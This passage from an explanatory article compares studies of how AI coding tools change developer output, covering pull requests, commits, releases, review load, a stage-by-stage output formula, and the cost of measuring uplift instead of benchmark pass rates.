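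The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss faults that nobody had found or that developers fixed in other ways.

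Much of the extra work fell on reviewers, and a count of merged pull requests doesn't measure how review changed. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

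In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) counted output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers with public projects on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The table gives the increases in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

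| Unit | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

When the effects of the three kinds of tool are added up, the study's main figures are about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The reported gain from the same tools could therefore be 30% or 180%, depending on whether releases or commits are counted.

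These percentages also give every developer equal weight, just as a pass rate gives every task equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Weighting all four quarters by their earlier output gives an increase in total commits of roughly 70%, compared with the 109% in the table.

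#### Why the two studies need not conflict

He et al. counted pull requests, which come before releases. The studies broadly agree on that measure, which increased by a factor of 1.46 at the company and 1.65 with interactive agents on GitHub. If pull requests double and releases rise by 30%, each release contains about 54% more pull requests on average. Users may be getting larger updates or changes they hardly notice, and neither count shows which.

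The studies also cover different work, as He and colleagues examined one company's private code and Demirer and colleagues examined public projects. The release figures come from a minority of the GitHub developers, since the method excludes anyone with no releases in the weeks before adoption. A project that publishes on a fixed schedule would show no increase in releases no matter how much more code its developers wrote.

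Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing and testing. They fitted a formula to the autocomplete results in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor $G$ and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

$$G'=\left(0.75\,G^{-3}+0.25\right)^{-1/3}.$$

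By the formula, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 43% and at the stage after that by 25%. Even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. The formula assumes that all stages behave alike, which is a strong simplification. It also underestimates the effect of agents on files, commits and pull requests, probably because agents help with those stages directly.

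More releases also do not necessarily mean more use. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before coding agents became widespread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, as estimated by Demirer and colleagues from the number of ratings. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

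Estimated research output likewise rises less than the amount of code. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula implies that research output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up important code less than routine code. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the estimate drops to about 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

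### Uplift as an alternative to benchmarks

Uplift is more relevant than a pass rate to an employer deciding whether to buy a tool or a government assessing its economic effects. It includes the time people spend writing prompts, waiting and correcting mistakes. It also includes the help people get from an agent's useful first draft, even if the agent can't finish the task and a benchmark would score the attempt as a failure.

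Measuring effects on real output is expensive. Becker and colleagues labelled recordings covering 143 hours, or 29% of the developers' working time, so the trial took about 490 hours of paid work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $74,000, not counting the researchers' time, for a single estimate with an interval 37 points wide. Testing 20 models this way would cost far more than running them all on a benchmark, and newer models would probably replace many of them before the results came out.

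Uplift estimates are also hard to apply to other settings. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

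Uplift can change even if the agents stay the same. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer advises companies to form smaller teams and move resources to the later stages of development. A company that did so might release more software with the same tools. The company in the study by He and colleagues kept up with its pull requests partly by merging some without human review. If it had required a person to review every change, its developers would probably have merged fewer pull requests, and its measured uplift would have been smaller.
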